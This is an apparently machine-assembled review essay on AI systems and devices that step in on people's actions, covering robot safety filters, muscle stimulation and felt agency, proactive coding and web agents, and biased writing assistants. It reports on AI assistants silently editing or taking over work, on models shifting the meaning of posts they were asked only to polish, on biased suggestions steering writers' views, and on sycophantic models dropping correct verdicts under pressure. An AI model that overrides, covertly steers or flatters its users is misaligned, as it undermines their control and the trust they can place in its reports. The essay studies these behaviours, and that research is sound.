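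Feng and colleagues tried both styles of filter. The one that searched for a nearby safe command gave smoother speeds for rules such as "move slowly near the sofa". The two differed less when the robot only had to avoid something. In simulation, the robot obeyed rules about speed in 93% of trials and reached its destination without breaking any rule in 90%. With vaguer instructions, such as being extra careful near stairs, it never broke the rule but reached its destination in only 6 of 10 trials. In the others it ran out of time because the forbidden area was too large or the filter kept overriding the route. A wheelchair with this filter would keep its user safe from the stairs, but the user might be unable to get past them.

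The form also can't express every instruction. If someone asks a robot to be quiet around a patient's bed, the language model has to translate "quiet" into a distance or a speed, because the form has no field for noise. A slow robot with a squeaking wheel could meet that requirement and still be noisy.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, avoid a fixed form by training a single network to estimate Q from camera images and a written rule, such as "avoid the milk box". In a block-moving task, the filter reduced collisions with forbidden objects from 76% of trials to 46%, but it also reduced task completion from 100% to 40%. In a separate test, the robot hit the forbidden object 26% of the time when the training data included such objects and 52% when it didn't. The filter had learned something about what the words meant, but far too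 little for anyone to rely on it near a person.

These experiments still used exact distances from the simulator to define failure during training. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether vision-language models could instead judge from images whether a robot had disturbed a forbidden object. The most accurate of eleven models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, judged 95% of the harmless images correctly but recognised only 56.4% of the failures. A filter trained on its judgements would learn that many failures were safe, though newer models may do better.

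A robot can also work out the rules for itself. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, in which a vision-language model identifies places in a scene that the robot should avoid, such as the area around a wet-floor sign or the gap between two traffic cones. The system marks these places on a map, and a control barrier function keeps the robot out of them. In simulation, CORE prevented 93.3% of attempts to enter such places. A version that generated its rules before observing the scene prevented 16.6%. A filter that only avoided physical obstacles prevented none, since a robot can fit between two cones.

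The model CORE used took about 4 seconds to interpret an image, while the barrier function ran many times faster using the latest map. In some failures, the model detected the danger only after the robot had reached it. CORE's guarantee that the robot will travel safely on at least 90% of journeys also depends on an estimate of how often the model detects hazards. The barrier function will not protect anyone from a hazard the model fails to detect. According to *HazardArena* (2026), which compares safe and unsafe versions of the same scene, a safety layer based on a vision-language model misses the same hazards as the model.

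### Failures that are not physical

A filter can also guard against failures that aren't tied to a physical location. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes using one in conversation. In its example, an AI is about to give advice that could lead someone to put an unsuitable bowl in a microwave, and a filter changes the reply to specify a microwave-safe one. A check for harmful language would not catch the original advice, because the harm would come from what the person did next.

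Pandya and colleagues applied this approach by defining failure by outcomes rather than wording. For a shopping agent, the margin is the budget minus the cart total. The agent has a limited number of steps to remove items before checkout, so V can be negative while steps remain, just as it can be before a car hits a lorry. Their filter kept the cart within a $50 budget from seven of eight starting points. GPT-4o did equally well without special training.

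In another of their tests, a language model played a driver, and the filter wrote a sentence urging a different action when the driver was about to do something dangerous. Crashes and other failures fell from 54.7% of drives to 25.4%. With a driver who listened only to advice that sounded urgent, they fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. The filter received the correct action in advance, so this tested how well it could persuade the driver, and real drivers may respond differently from a language model. The filter also gave advice at more than 60% of steps, which a person would probably find hard to bear.

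Training these filters required a simulator that showed what each action led to and a definition of failure fixed beforehand. Both are feasible for a bank balance but much harder to provide for a document, where failure might mean offending a colleague or weakening an argument. Nobody has a reliable simulator of how the colleague will react, and there is no obvious scale for measuring how far a draft is from giving offence. The filter would also need a fallback that was nearly always safe. Holding back an email is often safe, but not if it contains a warning that someone needs within the hour.

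Whether something is a mistake often depends on what the person is trying to do. A filter can keep a shopper under $50 without any information about what the shopper wants, because going over the limit is a failure whatever is in the cart. But to stop the shopper from buying the wrong book, it needs information about which book they meant to buy. A blunt sentence may be a mistake in one letter and the purpose of another. To correct it, an assistant has to infer what the writer intended, and then it loses the main advantage of a safety filter, which is that it works without inferring the person's goal.

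## Moving a person's body: timing and the sense of agency

A safety filter changes a command after the person has given it. Electrical muscle stimulation (EMS) can act sooner, because it moves the hand that gives the command. In most of the experiments, people tap a button when a light comes on, while a stimulator on the forearm bends their finger. As with the device that catches a falling ruler, the timing of the stimulation affects whether the movement feels like their own. Timing also matters for a steering assistant, which can turn the wheel before the driver reacts or at about the time the driver would have turned it.

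### Two measures of agency

In most of these studies, the person rates their sense of agency after a tap, on a scale that typically runs from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it"). The rating is a judgement after the event, and people tend to take credit for movements that turned out well.

Intentional binding is an indirect measure of the sense of agency, based on how long the interval between an act and its effect feels. The person watches a clock hand that circles every 2.56 seconds, presses a switch whenever they like and hears a tone 250 milliseconds (ms) later. They then report where the hand was when they pressed, or when the tone sounded. In other trials they press without hearing a tone, or hear a tone without pressing, which shows how accurately they judge each event by itself. When people press on purpose and hear the tone, they usually place the press later and the tone earlier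 than in those trials, so the interval feels shorter.

*The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding and explicit sense of agency* (Nagai, 2024) found this pattern in 48 people. When they pressed the switch themselves, the press seemed to come 36 ms later and the tone 86 ms earlier, shortening the perceived gap by 122 ms. When the stimulator pressed the switch with their finger, the press seemed to shift by only 13 ms, too little to distinguish from no shift. The tone, however, seemed to come 57 to 72 ms earlier even when the stimulator pressed the switch or the current caused only a tingle and didn't move the finger. Expecting a tone may be enough to make it seem early, so a shortened gap doesn't prove that the person felt responsible for the tone.

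The two measures can also contradict each other. In Nagai's next experiment, 17 people lifted a finger off the switch and pressed it again as fast as they could, while the stimulator fired at one of six moments within 100 ms of the lift. Only stimulation 20 ms after the lift significantly shifted the felt time of the press, the sign of an intentional act. But the median rating for those presses was 4 out of 7, and people gave significantly higher ratings to presses they made themselves with only a tingle from the electrodes. Those unaided presses were certainly intentional, yet their shift was not significant. The average shift was 23 ms in both conditions, and only the variation between people differed. The test is therefore weak evidence that 20 ms is a special moment.

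One explanation is that the measures capture different parts of the experience. Binding may reflect an immediate feeling of having moved, along with expectations about cause and effect, while a rating reflects a considered judgement of who was responsible. Ratings also depend on what else people have tried. In a third experiment, ten people experienced only the 20 ms timing and rated it higher than the earlier group had. A rating of 4 in one study may not mean the same as a 4 in another, so the safest comparisons are between conditions that the same people tried.

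### Speed gained and agency lost

In *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) looked for a time to apply electrical muscle stimulation that would make people faster but still let them feel that they had acted. Twelve people each tapped a target on a touchscreen 50 times, as fast as they could. The stimulator bent their ring finger at a random moment between 200 ms before the target appeared and 400 ms after. Vibrating motors on the arm masked the tingling of the current, because it might have affected people's ratings of agency.

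When the stimulator fired just as the target appeared, people tapped far faster than anyone can react, and rated those taps 1.25 on average. When it fired about 300 ms later, they rated the taps 6.81 but gained no speed. For the range in between, Kasahara and colleagues fitted a curve. Let G be the number of milliseconds by which a tap beats the person's usual reaction time, and let A be the agency rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Then

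A = 1 / (1 + exp(0.017 × (G − 77.6))).

| Speed gained (G) | Agency according to the curve (A) |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0.79 |
| 40 ms | 0.65 |
| 80 ms | 0.49 |
| 160 ms | 0.20 |

The paper's best-known figure, a gain of 80 ms, is the midpoint of this curve. The researchers chose the midpoint because it gives equal weight to speed and agency. At that point, the average rating was halfway between feeling one had made the tap and feeling one had not. Individual ratings varied. One participant's switched from high to low over a narrow range of timings, while another's fell gradually, and that person admitted to being unsure of the answers.

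The stimulator takes about 40 ms to produce a tap, so an 80 ms gain for someone who normally reacts in 280 ms means firing it 280 − 80 − 40 = 160 ms after the target appears. Kasahara and colleagues tried this timing on twelve new people. The stimulator fired at the same moment in both conditions, but people rated their agency significantly higher when they were trying to tap than when they were told to relax (average rating 1.1). Reaction times did not differ significantly between the two conditions, so the stimulator probably determined when the finger tapped in both, but wanting to tap raised the rating.

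People still gave significantly higher ratings, 6.4 on average, to taps they made on their own while feeling only a tingle. The timing may also have suited this group less well than the first. Their practice taps averaged 229 ms, and the stimulation should have produced a tap at about 200 ms, so the typical gain was probably closer to 30 ms than 80 ms. The fastest person already averaged 180 ms, so the stimulation would not have sped up their typical tap.

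Kasahara and colleagues relied on ratings because intentional binding would have been ambiguous. People often pressed the screen themselves just after the stimulator had moved their finger to tap it, so the time at which they felt the press happen could have referred to either press.

### What remains when the device comes off

In 2021, Kasahara, Takada and colleagues, in *Preserving Agency During Electrical Muscle Stimulation Training Speeds up Reaction Time Directly After Removing EMS*, tested whether people stay faster once the stimulator is removed. They first repeated the timing study with 18 people and a sensor accurate to a millisecond. They settled on a gain of 40 ms, at which 15 of the 18 still had an agency score above one half. They attributed the drop from the earlier study's 80 ms to the better sensor, which replaced a laptop's touchscreen.

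Seventeen of these people then trained on three days, with a different timing each day. They made 30 taps without the stimulator, then two blocks of 30 with it, each followed by 30 without it.

| Stimulation during training | Agency expected during training | Unaided reactions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| As the light came on | Little or none | 3.9 ms faster |
| Timed to beat the person's own reaction by 40 ms | Partial | 8.1 ms faster |
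| After the person's own reaction | Full or nearly full | 0.9 ms slower |

Only the 8.1 ms gain differed significantly from zero. It was significantly larger than the result for late stimulation, but not significantly larger than the 3.9 ms from immediate stimulation.

The paper concludes that preserving agency is key to the lasting effect, but the comparisons don't establish this. Late stimulation preserved the most agency but had no benefit, which suggests that people have to experience faster movement during training. Isolating the effect of agency requires comparing the two timings that made people faster, and the difference between them could have been due to chance. Some participants also said they gave up trying when the stimulator fired at once because they could never keep up with it, so reduced effort could explain part of the difference. The unaided tests came within minutes of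 training, so they measured a brief adaptation and don't show whether physical guidance helps people learn over the longer term.

### Individual timing in a shooting game

Kim, Kang and colleagues, in *Becoming a Rapid Shooter in a Game Using Embodied Electrical Muscle Stimulation* (2025), moved from tapping to a game in which players shoot enemies and spare hostages. They first measured the midpoint of the agency curve for 13 people. It averaged 46.8 ms but ranged from −4 ms to 121.7 ms. For the person at −4 ms, any gain in speed reduced their sense of agency by more than half. A single setting would therefore feel intrusive to some people and leave others slower than they could be.

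New players then tried the game with the average timing, with their own timing, with immediate stimulation and with none. These are the means for the nine people in the analysis, calculated from the published figures for two subgroups.

| | Reaction time | Agency (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No stimulation | 267 ms | 6.8 |
| Average timing | 205 ms | 4.1 |
| Individual timing | 216 ms | 4.2 |
| Immediate stimulation | 116 ms | 2.5 |

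The two adjusted timings preserved more of people's sense of agency than immediate stimulation did, but agency was still significantly lower than without the device. Kim and colleagues nevertheless write that these timings improved reactions without compromising agency. Individual timing was not significantly better than average timing for either speed or agency. The claimed benefit of individual timing comes from a subgroup of four people, and even in that subgroup the two timings did not differ significantly.

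The game seems to require a decision, but the device's task was easy. According to the paper, the stimulation came after an enemy appeared. The software already had the right answer, so the experiment could not show what happens when the device stimulates a player who wants to hold back.

### Helping an intention or replacing it

One way to avoid forcing a movement is to use stimulation too weak to cause one. In *Primed Action*, Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes (2025) used a magnetic coil against the head to send a single pulse into the part of the brain that controls movement. The pulse had about 81% of the strength needed to make the muscle respond. It was meant to prepare the brain to act, so that people moved sooner once they chose to.

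Twelve people rated their agency significantly higher with this method than with muscle stimulation adjusted to give a similar speed. Their ratings did not differ significantly from those for a sham pulse aimed elsewhere on the head. But reaction times did not differ significantly between the conditions in the main test (p = 0.097), though an alternative analysis that accounted for variation between trials suggested a gain of about 8 ms. People may have kept their sense of agency because the method helped them very little.

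*Myo Action* (Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) presents a device, Myo-Action, that is triggered by the person's own muscle. It detects the electrical activity that begins in a muscle shortly before the finger moves, and starts stimulating the same muscle about 0.3 ms later. This still saves time because a voluntary contraction builds up gradually, starting with small, slow muscle fibres, while an electric current activates fast and slow fibres together. In a simple tapping test with twelve people, average reaction time fell from 198.6 to 175.3 ms.

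The same people then did a test in which a green light meant "tap" and a red light meant "hold still". For comparison, they also used a stimulator with fixed timing, like the one in *Preemptive Action*. It fired about 179 ms after either light.

| | Agency on green | Agency on red | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myo-Action | 5.3 | 6.1 | 89.2% |
| Fixed timing | 3.5 | 1.5 | 50.4% |

On green trials, the person wants to tap, so the finger taps whether the device follows their intention or ignores it. On red trials, a device that follows their intention does nothing, while one that ignores it makes them tap against their will. If people responded correctly to every green light, the 50.4% means they managed to hold still on fewer than one red light in a hundred. Several participants described losing all control on red trials, and some stopped paying attention.

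An assistant that turned the wheel at the moment drivers usually move out to pass a cyclist would have the same problem. Drivers who meant to pass might welcome it, but the assistant would also steer out when a driver had decided to wait behind the cyclist. A test that included only drivers who meant to pass could not reveal this.

The fixed timing was faster on green trials, at 232 ms compared with 242 ms for Myo-Action, but Myo-Action usually did not fire when the person stayed still. Myo-Action was only 16 ms faster than people's unaided practice trials, and since those came first, some of that gain may be due to practice. Most of Myo-Action's mistakes came from firing when the person had not meant to move.

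A muscle signal also doesn't always reflect a considered decision. If someone starts to tap on red by mistake, Myo-Action will complete the tap sooner and leave them less time to stop it. In a car, such a device would speed up a startled jerk of the wheel as readily as a deliberate swerve. It wouldn't help a driver who had fallen asleep and whose arms were slack. Because it waits for the person's muscle signal, it avoids most wrong overrides, but it can't correct an error the person misses.

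### Language models that choose the movement

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the movement beforehand and only its timing varied. *Hand by Hand* (Xiang, Lei et al., 2025) instead used a language model to decide which way to move a trainee pilot's arm. Its system, FlightAxis, gives GPT-4o instrument readings from a flight simulator every second, along with relevant passages from flight manuals. If the aircraft drifts from its proper path, the stimulator moves the trainee's forearm to correct the control stick, and a voice names the instrument to check. The stimulation is meant as a suggestion, and trainees can still move the stick the other way.

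Xiang and colleagues first tested four patterns of current on five people. A pulse that rose and then faded gave them the strongest feeling of controlling their own movements, so FlightAxis uses it to prompt a new action. To correct a trainee's mistake, FlightAxis uses a pulse that grows stronger, because people could feel its direction more clearly, even though they felt slightly less in control.

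GPT-4o's output was correct an average of 93.2% of the time across four flying tasks, which means about four wrong judgements a minute at one judgement a second. This average weights the tasks equally, but 86% of the 6,747 records came from take-off and climb, where the model did best. Weighting the records equally gives about 95%, or three errors a minute. Some errors were failures to complete a step or follow the required format, which did not necessarily move an arm the wrong way. Correct judgements can also arrive too late. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge delays of several seconds and say that faster tasks would need a different arrangement, such as a model running locally.

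They then taught 36 beginners to make steep turns, some with FlightAxis and some without. Everyone took a test without the device before and after training. Completion times improved by 26.4 seconds in the assisted group and 15.6 in the other, a difference that could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.220). The paper's abstract reports significantly shorter completion times, which these results don't support. The groups also didn't differ significantly in speed control, bank angle or heading.

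The only significant difference in performance between the groups was in how well they held altitude. According to the printed averages, the share of time spent at the right altitude rose by 21 percentage points in the unassisted group and by only 2 in the assisted one. The paper presents this difference as a success for FlightAxis, but unless it swapped these numbers, the result favours training without the device. The trainees mostly liked FlightAxis, but they wanted more accurate directions to avoid overcorrection and thought it might restrict experienced pilots.

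*Generative Muscle Stimulation* (Ho, Nith and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that acts only when the user asks for help. For example, a user who can't open an unfamiliar window says so aloud. A camera in their glasses records the scene, a suit records their posture, and GPT-4.1 works out a series of movements. A separate program with fixed rules then checks the movements against the limits of human joints. In one test, the model suggested turning the wrist by 180 degrees, which is farther than a wrist can turn, so the program spread the turn across the wrist, elbow and shoulder.

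Ho and colleagues' system takes about 24 seconds to prepare its instructions. It then announces which parts of the body it will move and waits for the user to agree. The user can stop it by speaking or by moving against the stimulation. *Preemptive Action* tried to preserve agency by moving people close to when they would have moved anyway, whereas Ho and colleagues rely on the user's permission and ability to stop the system.

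Ho and colleagues compared the system's instructions for twelve tasks with sequences written by experts, which averaged about eight gestures. Turning the system's version into the experts' took about 10 changes, compared with 19 for GPT-4.1 without the system's additional checks. Many of these changes may not matter, since people can open a window in more than one way, but a wearer should expect some wrong movements.

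Ho and colleagues included deliberate errors in a study with twelve people and six tasks. The system sometimes used the wrong order, moved the wrong limb or made a movement that had no purpose. Participants generally recovered and finished the task by asking the system to repeat the movements or slow down, describing the problem again, and using the parts that were right. This is encouraging for tasks like opening a window, where a person can see that the window is still shut and try again. It is much weaker evidence that people could recover from errors in flight, when the aircraft keeps moving as the trainee works out what went wrong.

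A person can also realistically stop a slow turn of the arm by moving against the stimulation, but a tap is over in a fraction of a second, which is too fast to stop this way. In the Myo-Action experiment, people who were trying to hold still almost never managed to resist the fixed-timing stimulator.

Users of *Generative Muscle Stimulation* can also choose a weaker current that only nudges the limb, or one they only feel on the skin. *Adaptive Electrical Muscle Stimulation Improves Muscle Memory* (Choudhary, Nith and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the help automatically for people learning sequences of finger movements. The system plays the whole sequence when the learner makes many errors. As the learner improves, it lifts the wrong finger and moves the right one, and later it only lifts the wrong finger. The researchers call that last form a warning, although lifting a finger off a key is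 closer to a block. They found that this method improved recall and that participants preferred it.

Human Operator (2026) also connects an AI model to muscle stimulation. The prototype shows that such a device is possible, but without a controlled study, it doesn't establish how often the movements are right or whether wearers feel in control.

### Feeling in control without having control

These results raise an objection to using the sense of agency as a goal. If a device acts at the right moment, people may feel in control of something the device did. *Preemptive Action* provides direct evidence of this. One participant explained that a rating of 7 meant they had not noticed the stimulation moving them, yet in many of those trials the stimulator had acted before they did. Two participants never realised that the stimulator's timing varied.

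The feeling was partly right, because these people wanted to tap and their fingers tapped. They were wrong about what had moved the finger, and perhaps about whether they could still have stopped it. The feeling disappeared under the same stimulation when Kasahara and colleagues told people to relax, and it largely disappeared on Myo-Action's red trials with fixed timing. People therefore notice when a machine moves them against a clear intention, and the illusion depends on the machine producing the movement they want to make.

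It could last longer when someone has no clear intention yet. People often justify a choice after making it, and Kasahara and colleagues suggest that a device could force a choice that the person then defends as their own. They gave participants no choices so that this could not affect the results. Neither their experiment nor the one with red and green lights tests this possibility, because the right response was clear in both. A driver who hadn't decided whether to pass the cyclist might accept the car's movement as their own decision.

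Average ratings are also a poor way to detect rare losses of control. With fixed timing, people rated their agency 3.5 when they wanted to tap and 1.5 when they didn't. If the device acted against them once in a hundred movements, the average would fall only to 3.48. Similarly, Lunar Lander players felt that their inputs counted as much with an assistant as when they flew alone. They may have been right about most of the flight, but their ratings can't show whether they could have refused a particular correction.

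Intentional binding has the same limitation because it also measures experience rather than control. Researchers can test control more directly by giving people a reason to do something other than what the device predicts. In a driving simulator, they could ask some drivers to change their minds halfway through passing a cyclist, then record how often and how quickly the car follows the new decision.

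## Language models that step in during writing, coding and web tasks

An assistant that works on text or web pages can change a document, program or order form directly while the person is looking at another part of the screen. Most software can undo such a change, but only after someone notices it.

### Four ways to intervene

Suppose a programmer deletes a safety check because another part of the program now does the same job. The deletion looks like a mistake to an assistant that has read only the file being edited. The table shows the assistant's options.

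| Form | What the assistant does | How to undo it | Who notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested suggestion | Proposes restoring the check | Dismiss or ignore it | The programmer, who also pays for the interruption |
| Silent edit | Puts the check back without a message | Restore the earlier version, once someone finds the change | Possibly nobody until a colleague reviews the code |
| Refusal | Declines to publish the program | Publish it by hand, if the programmer has the means | The programmer, immediately |
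| Takeover | Rewrites that part of the program and publishes it | Restore the code, though not any emails the program has sent since | The programmer if watching, otherwise the program's users |

An assistant defers to a person when it only makes a suggestion, and overrides them when it silently edits their work or takes over. If a programmer can publish only through the assistant, a refusal blocks them; otherwise, it delays them by a few minutes.

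When a person asks a model to edit their writing, it can also change their meaning without telling them. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, had nine language models improve social media posts on contested topics and told them to preserve each post's meaning. They scored every post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after the edit. Gemma 3 12B raised the scores on every topic tested except atheism, where it lowered them. Most of the other models showed similar shifts.

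Tsirtsis and colleagues counted only rewrites that stayed on the author's side of the issue. An author who checked that the new version still supported gun control, for example, would have found nothing wrong, even if a mild opinion had become a strong one. A model's stated opinion is only a rough guide to how it will edit, because the two were moderately correlated overall, but on atheism the models expressed positive opinions and still shifted posts against it.

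### When to interrupt a programmer

Suggestions are easier to notice, so how disruptive they are depends largely on when they appear. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested a coding assistant based on GPT-4o with 65 students. It offered suggestions when a student had been idle for five seconds, and immediately when a program produced an error. Each suggestion began as a one-line summary that the student could open or ignore. Every student spent 20 minutes with one of three versions of the assistant and 20 minutes with an ordinary chatbot.

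| Version | Increase in tests passed, compared with the chatbot | Students who preferred it to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions only | 18% | 90% |
| Suggestions with a preview of the edited code | 12.1% | 80% |
| More frequent suggestions | 11.6% | 47% |

The third version could offer suggestions every 5 seconds instead of every 20, and showed five at a time instead of three. It helped about as much as the preview version, but far fewer students wanted it, so most of the downside of interrupting them would not have shown up in test scores alone.

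Some of the productivity gains may have come not from the unrequested suggestions but from the other assistants' access to the students' code, which the chatbot lacked. One student complained that the chatbot was useless because it couldn't see their code.

*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) compared three versions of a GPT-4 coding assistant with 18 students. The first mostly waited for requests. The second could also send messages or edit the code unprompted, and the third did the same but displayed its own cursor and a note about what it was doing. Tasks took about 17 minutes on average, with no significant difference between the versions. On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated disruption at 1.6 for the first version, 4.6 for the second and 3.8 for the third. The visible cursor may have helped, but the difference between the last two ratings could have been due to chance. One student found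 working with the second version chaotic because nothing showed which part of the code had changed.

Of the 398 unprompted interventions in that study, students used 53%, ignored 35% and found 12% disruptive. Some of the disruption came from misreading the students' behaviour. The designers had assumed that students had attention to spare during long pauses, but students said they were often thinking hard. The assistant also treated comments in the code as requests for help, although one student wrote them as private notes. Chen and colleagues' assistant relied on pauses too, so it may have interrupted some students while they were thinking hard.

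Professional programmers also cared about timing. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded 229 offers of help during five days of ordinary work. Developers opened 52% of the offers that appeared after they committed changes (saved finished work to the project's history), 46% of those that followed an unclear request to the AI, and only 31% of those that appeared after they rejected an AI edit. They actively dismissed 62% of the offers that followed a rejected edit, and one developer compared these offers to advertising.

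An assistant that offers an alternative immediately after a developer rejects an edit makes that manual override less useful, even though the developer still has a problem to solve. But if the assistant waits until a commit, the error is already in the project's history. That delay is acceptable for untidy code but not for a command that deletes a database.

Developers who opened a suggestion didn't necessarily trust it. Only 27% of the 15 developers surveyed rated the suggestions as reliable, and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. Developers took 45 seconds on average to respond to code from unrequested suggestions, compared with 101 seconds for code they had asked for. Kuo and colleagues interpret the faster responses as a sign that the unrequested suggestions fitted the work better. Another possible reason is that people ask for help with harder problems. A fast response can also be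 a bad sign. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) cites earlier research in which developers dismissed badly timed completions without reading them.

### When people take over from a web agent

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) studied the reverse arrangement, in which an AI agent does the task and a person can take over. Twenty people each completed 20 tasks on real websites, such as finding a flight within a budget. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, and each person chose the other ten. The agent, which used GPT-4o, highlighted each click or entry before making it. The person could let it continue, pause it or do the step themselves.

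On the shared tasks, people performed an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps. On the tasks they had chosen, they performed 0.9 of 7.0. (The paper also gives a total of 1,476 human steps, about three times what these averages imply, so the true frequency is uncertain.)

People took over when the agent clicked the wrong thing, repeated a useless action, or struggled with menus or tests meant to keep out bots. They also took over when it did something reasonable that they didn't want. For example, someone who had asked for toothpaste might not think to name a brand until the agent chose one they didn't want. Some people also stopped the agent before it could make a mistake they couldn't undo.

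Guo and colleagues grouped the participants by how often, how much and how late they intervened, and by whether they then gave control back.

- "Hands-off" users rarely or never intervened.
- "Hands-on" users intervened often and sometimes returned control.
- "Collaborative" users made short corrections, usually earlier in the task, and nearly always returned control.
- "Takeover" users stepped in late and tended to finish the task themselves.

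The researchers told the grouping program to find four groups among only 20 people, so a larger sample might divide differently.

They then trained models to predict, before each step, whether the person would intervene. The best model was right 85.3% of the time, the same as always predicting no intervention. People intervened in about 37 of the 251 test steps. The model flagged 16 steps, 8 of them correctly, and missed about 29 interventions. The 61.4% to 63.4% improvement in accuracy described in the abstract is in percentage points, relative to untrained versions that were right only 24% and 18% of the time.

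Interventions are rare, which makes accuracy a poor measure, so Guo and colleagues also used a timing score that rewards predicting the exact step and penalises earlier false alarms. The best trained model scored 0.303 out of 1, barely above Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored 0.293 without special training. Letting Claude reason before it answered lowered its score to 0.164. These models are now old, and newer ones may predict better.

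Finally, the researchers built an agent that asked for the person's input only when a model predicted that they would intervene. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original 20 participants had rated the earlier agent. Only four people used both agents, and they used the new one second. The researchers attribute the gain entirely to the predictions, but no group used the old agent at the same time, so they can't rule out other causes. People may have liked being asked less often, and their ratings don't measure whether the agent did its tasks correctly.

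The study therefore offers only indirect evidence about assistants that override people. Its models learned to predict when a person would step in, which is different from judging when an assistant should. The assistant would also have to infer which brand a shopper wants, whereas a person correcting an agent already knows. The differences between users probably carry over in some form, but someone who often corrects a machine may or may not welcome its corrections. The "collaborative" pattern is a sensible model for an assistant, because making a short correction and then returning control limits the harm if the correction was wrong.

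### How an accepted suggestion can steer the writer

Shoppers and programmers can often check a suggestion against a goal they already have, but writers may still be working out what they think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant influenced the opinions in their posts, as rated by independent judges, and their answers to a survey afterwards.

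Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), which reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about questions such as whether felons should be allowed to vote, and the attitudes of those who received biased autocomplete suggestions moved towards the AI's position. The shift was about half a point on a five-point scale, according to Particle.news. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports that most participants were unaware of the bias and its influence.

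Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than a list of ready-made arguments. The researchers think people persuade themselves by writing the biased view in their own essays. That can't be the whole explanation if, as Particle.news reports, people's views shifted even when they didn't accept the suggested text.

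*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes another way a suggestion can steer someone. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. Suppose a writer would agree with three arguments for a policy and three against it. If the assistant suggests only the arguments in favour, the writer can end up with a one-sided essay and sincerely agree with every sentence, without having decided to leave out the arguments against.

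AI agents can sway experts too. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in cause and effect to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether a farm advice programme should continue. At four points, they had to choose between two defensible methods, and the agent argued honestly for the one a coin flip had selected. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

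More than half of them considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. If they had already taken a position, they were 53 percentage points more likely to change it when the agent disagreed than when it agreed.

The specialists still did better with AI than without it, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). Serious flaws appeared in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 to 65 minutes with AI. An assistant can therefore correct errors and settle matters of judgement in the same session. A high acceptance rate is not enough to tell the two apart, because people may accept an arbitrary preference as readily as a correction.

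Suggestions can also change whether people answer at all. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With the advice available, people almost never declined to answer. They answered correctly about a third as often as people without AI, yet were nearly twice as confident. This happened even when the advice simply appeared on the screen. Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect but didn't remove it. An unrequested suggestion therefore does harm beyond the interruption if it is wrong and the person would otherwise have stopped to check.

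### Giving up a correct answer

Language models also sometimes make the opposite mistake, abandoning a correct answer because the user objects. This is a form of *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls a change from a right answer to a wrong one "regressive" and a change from wrong to right "progressive". A model that never changed its answer would avoid regressive changes, but it would also ignore users who were right.

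*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) measured both with Claude Opus 4.7, which judged whether AI agents had completed their tasks. The researchers added a remark that contradicted the verdict Claude gave without it. The remark's writer offered no evidence and admitted to having only skimmed the work. The results for four sets of tasks are below.

| Tasks | Correct verdicts that became wrong | Wrong verdicts that became correct | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
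|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 48% | 71% | 74% | 57% |
| Files | 40% | 68% | 83% | 61% |
| Search | 36% | 81% | 72% | 69% |
| Command line | 39% | 44% | 63% | 54% |

Claude changed its verdict more often when it had been wrong, so it was still using some of the evidence. But most of its initial verdicts were right, which gave it more opportunities to change for the worse. Across the four sets, it lost 141 correct verdicts and gained 83. The remark came from Claude's instructions, not from a user arguing with it, so the rates in conversation may differ.

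Earlier models often changed their answers under even less pressure. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites work by Laban and colleagues in which asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers on average across ten models. It also warns that the wording of a test affects the result, so rates from different tests aren't directly comparable. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), three models gave in more often when the user repeated a wrong opinion. Repetition by the same person adds almost no evidence, so a well-designed assistant would give it little weight.

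Newer models aren't clearly less sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave more reasons for the user's view than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. The Transmitter describes a study in *Science* in which 11 models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than other people did, and participants trusted the sycophantic answers more. If users also rate such answers more highly, a developer who relies on ratings to decide how heavily to penalise wrong overrides could end up with an assistant that rarely tells people they are wrong.

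### Stated confidence and the decision to override

The threshold for overriding requires a probability that the person is making an error, and the simplest way to get one from a language model is to ask it for an estimate. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the confidence that 15 models stated in their answers to 200 questions. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better.

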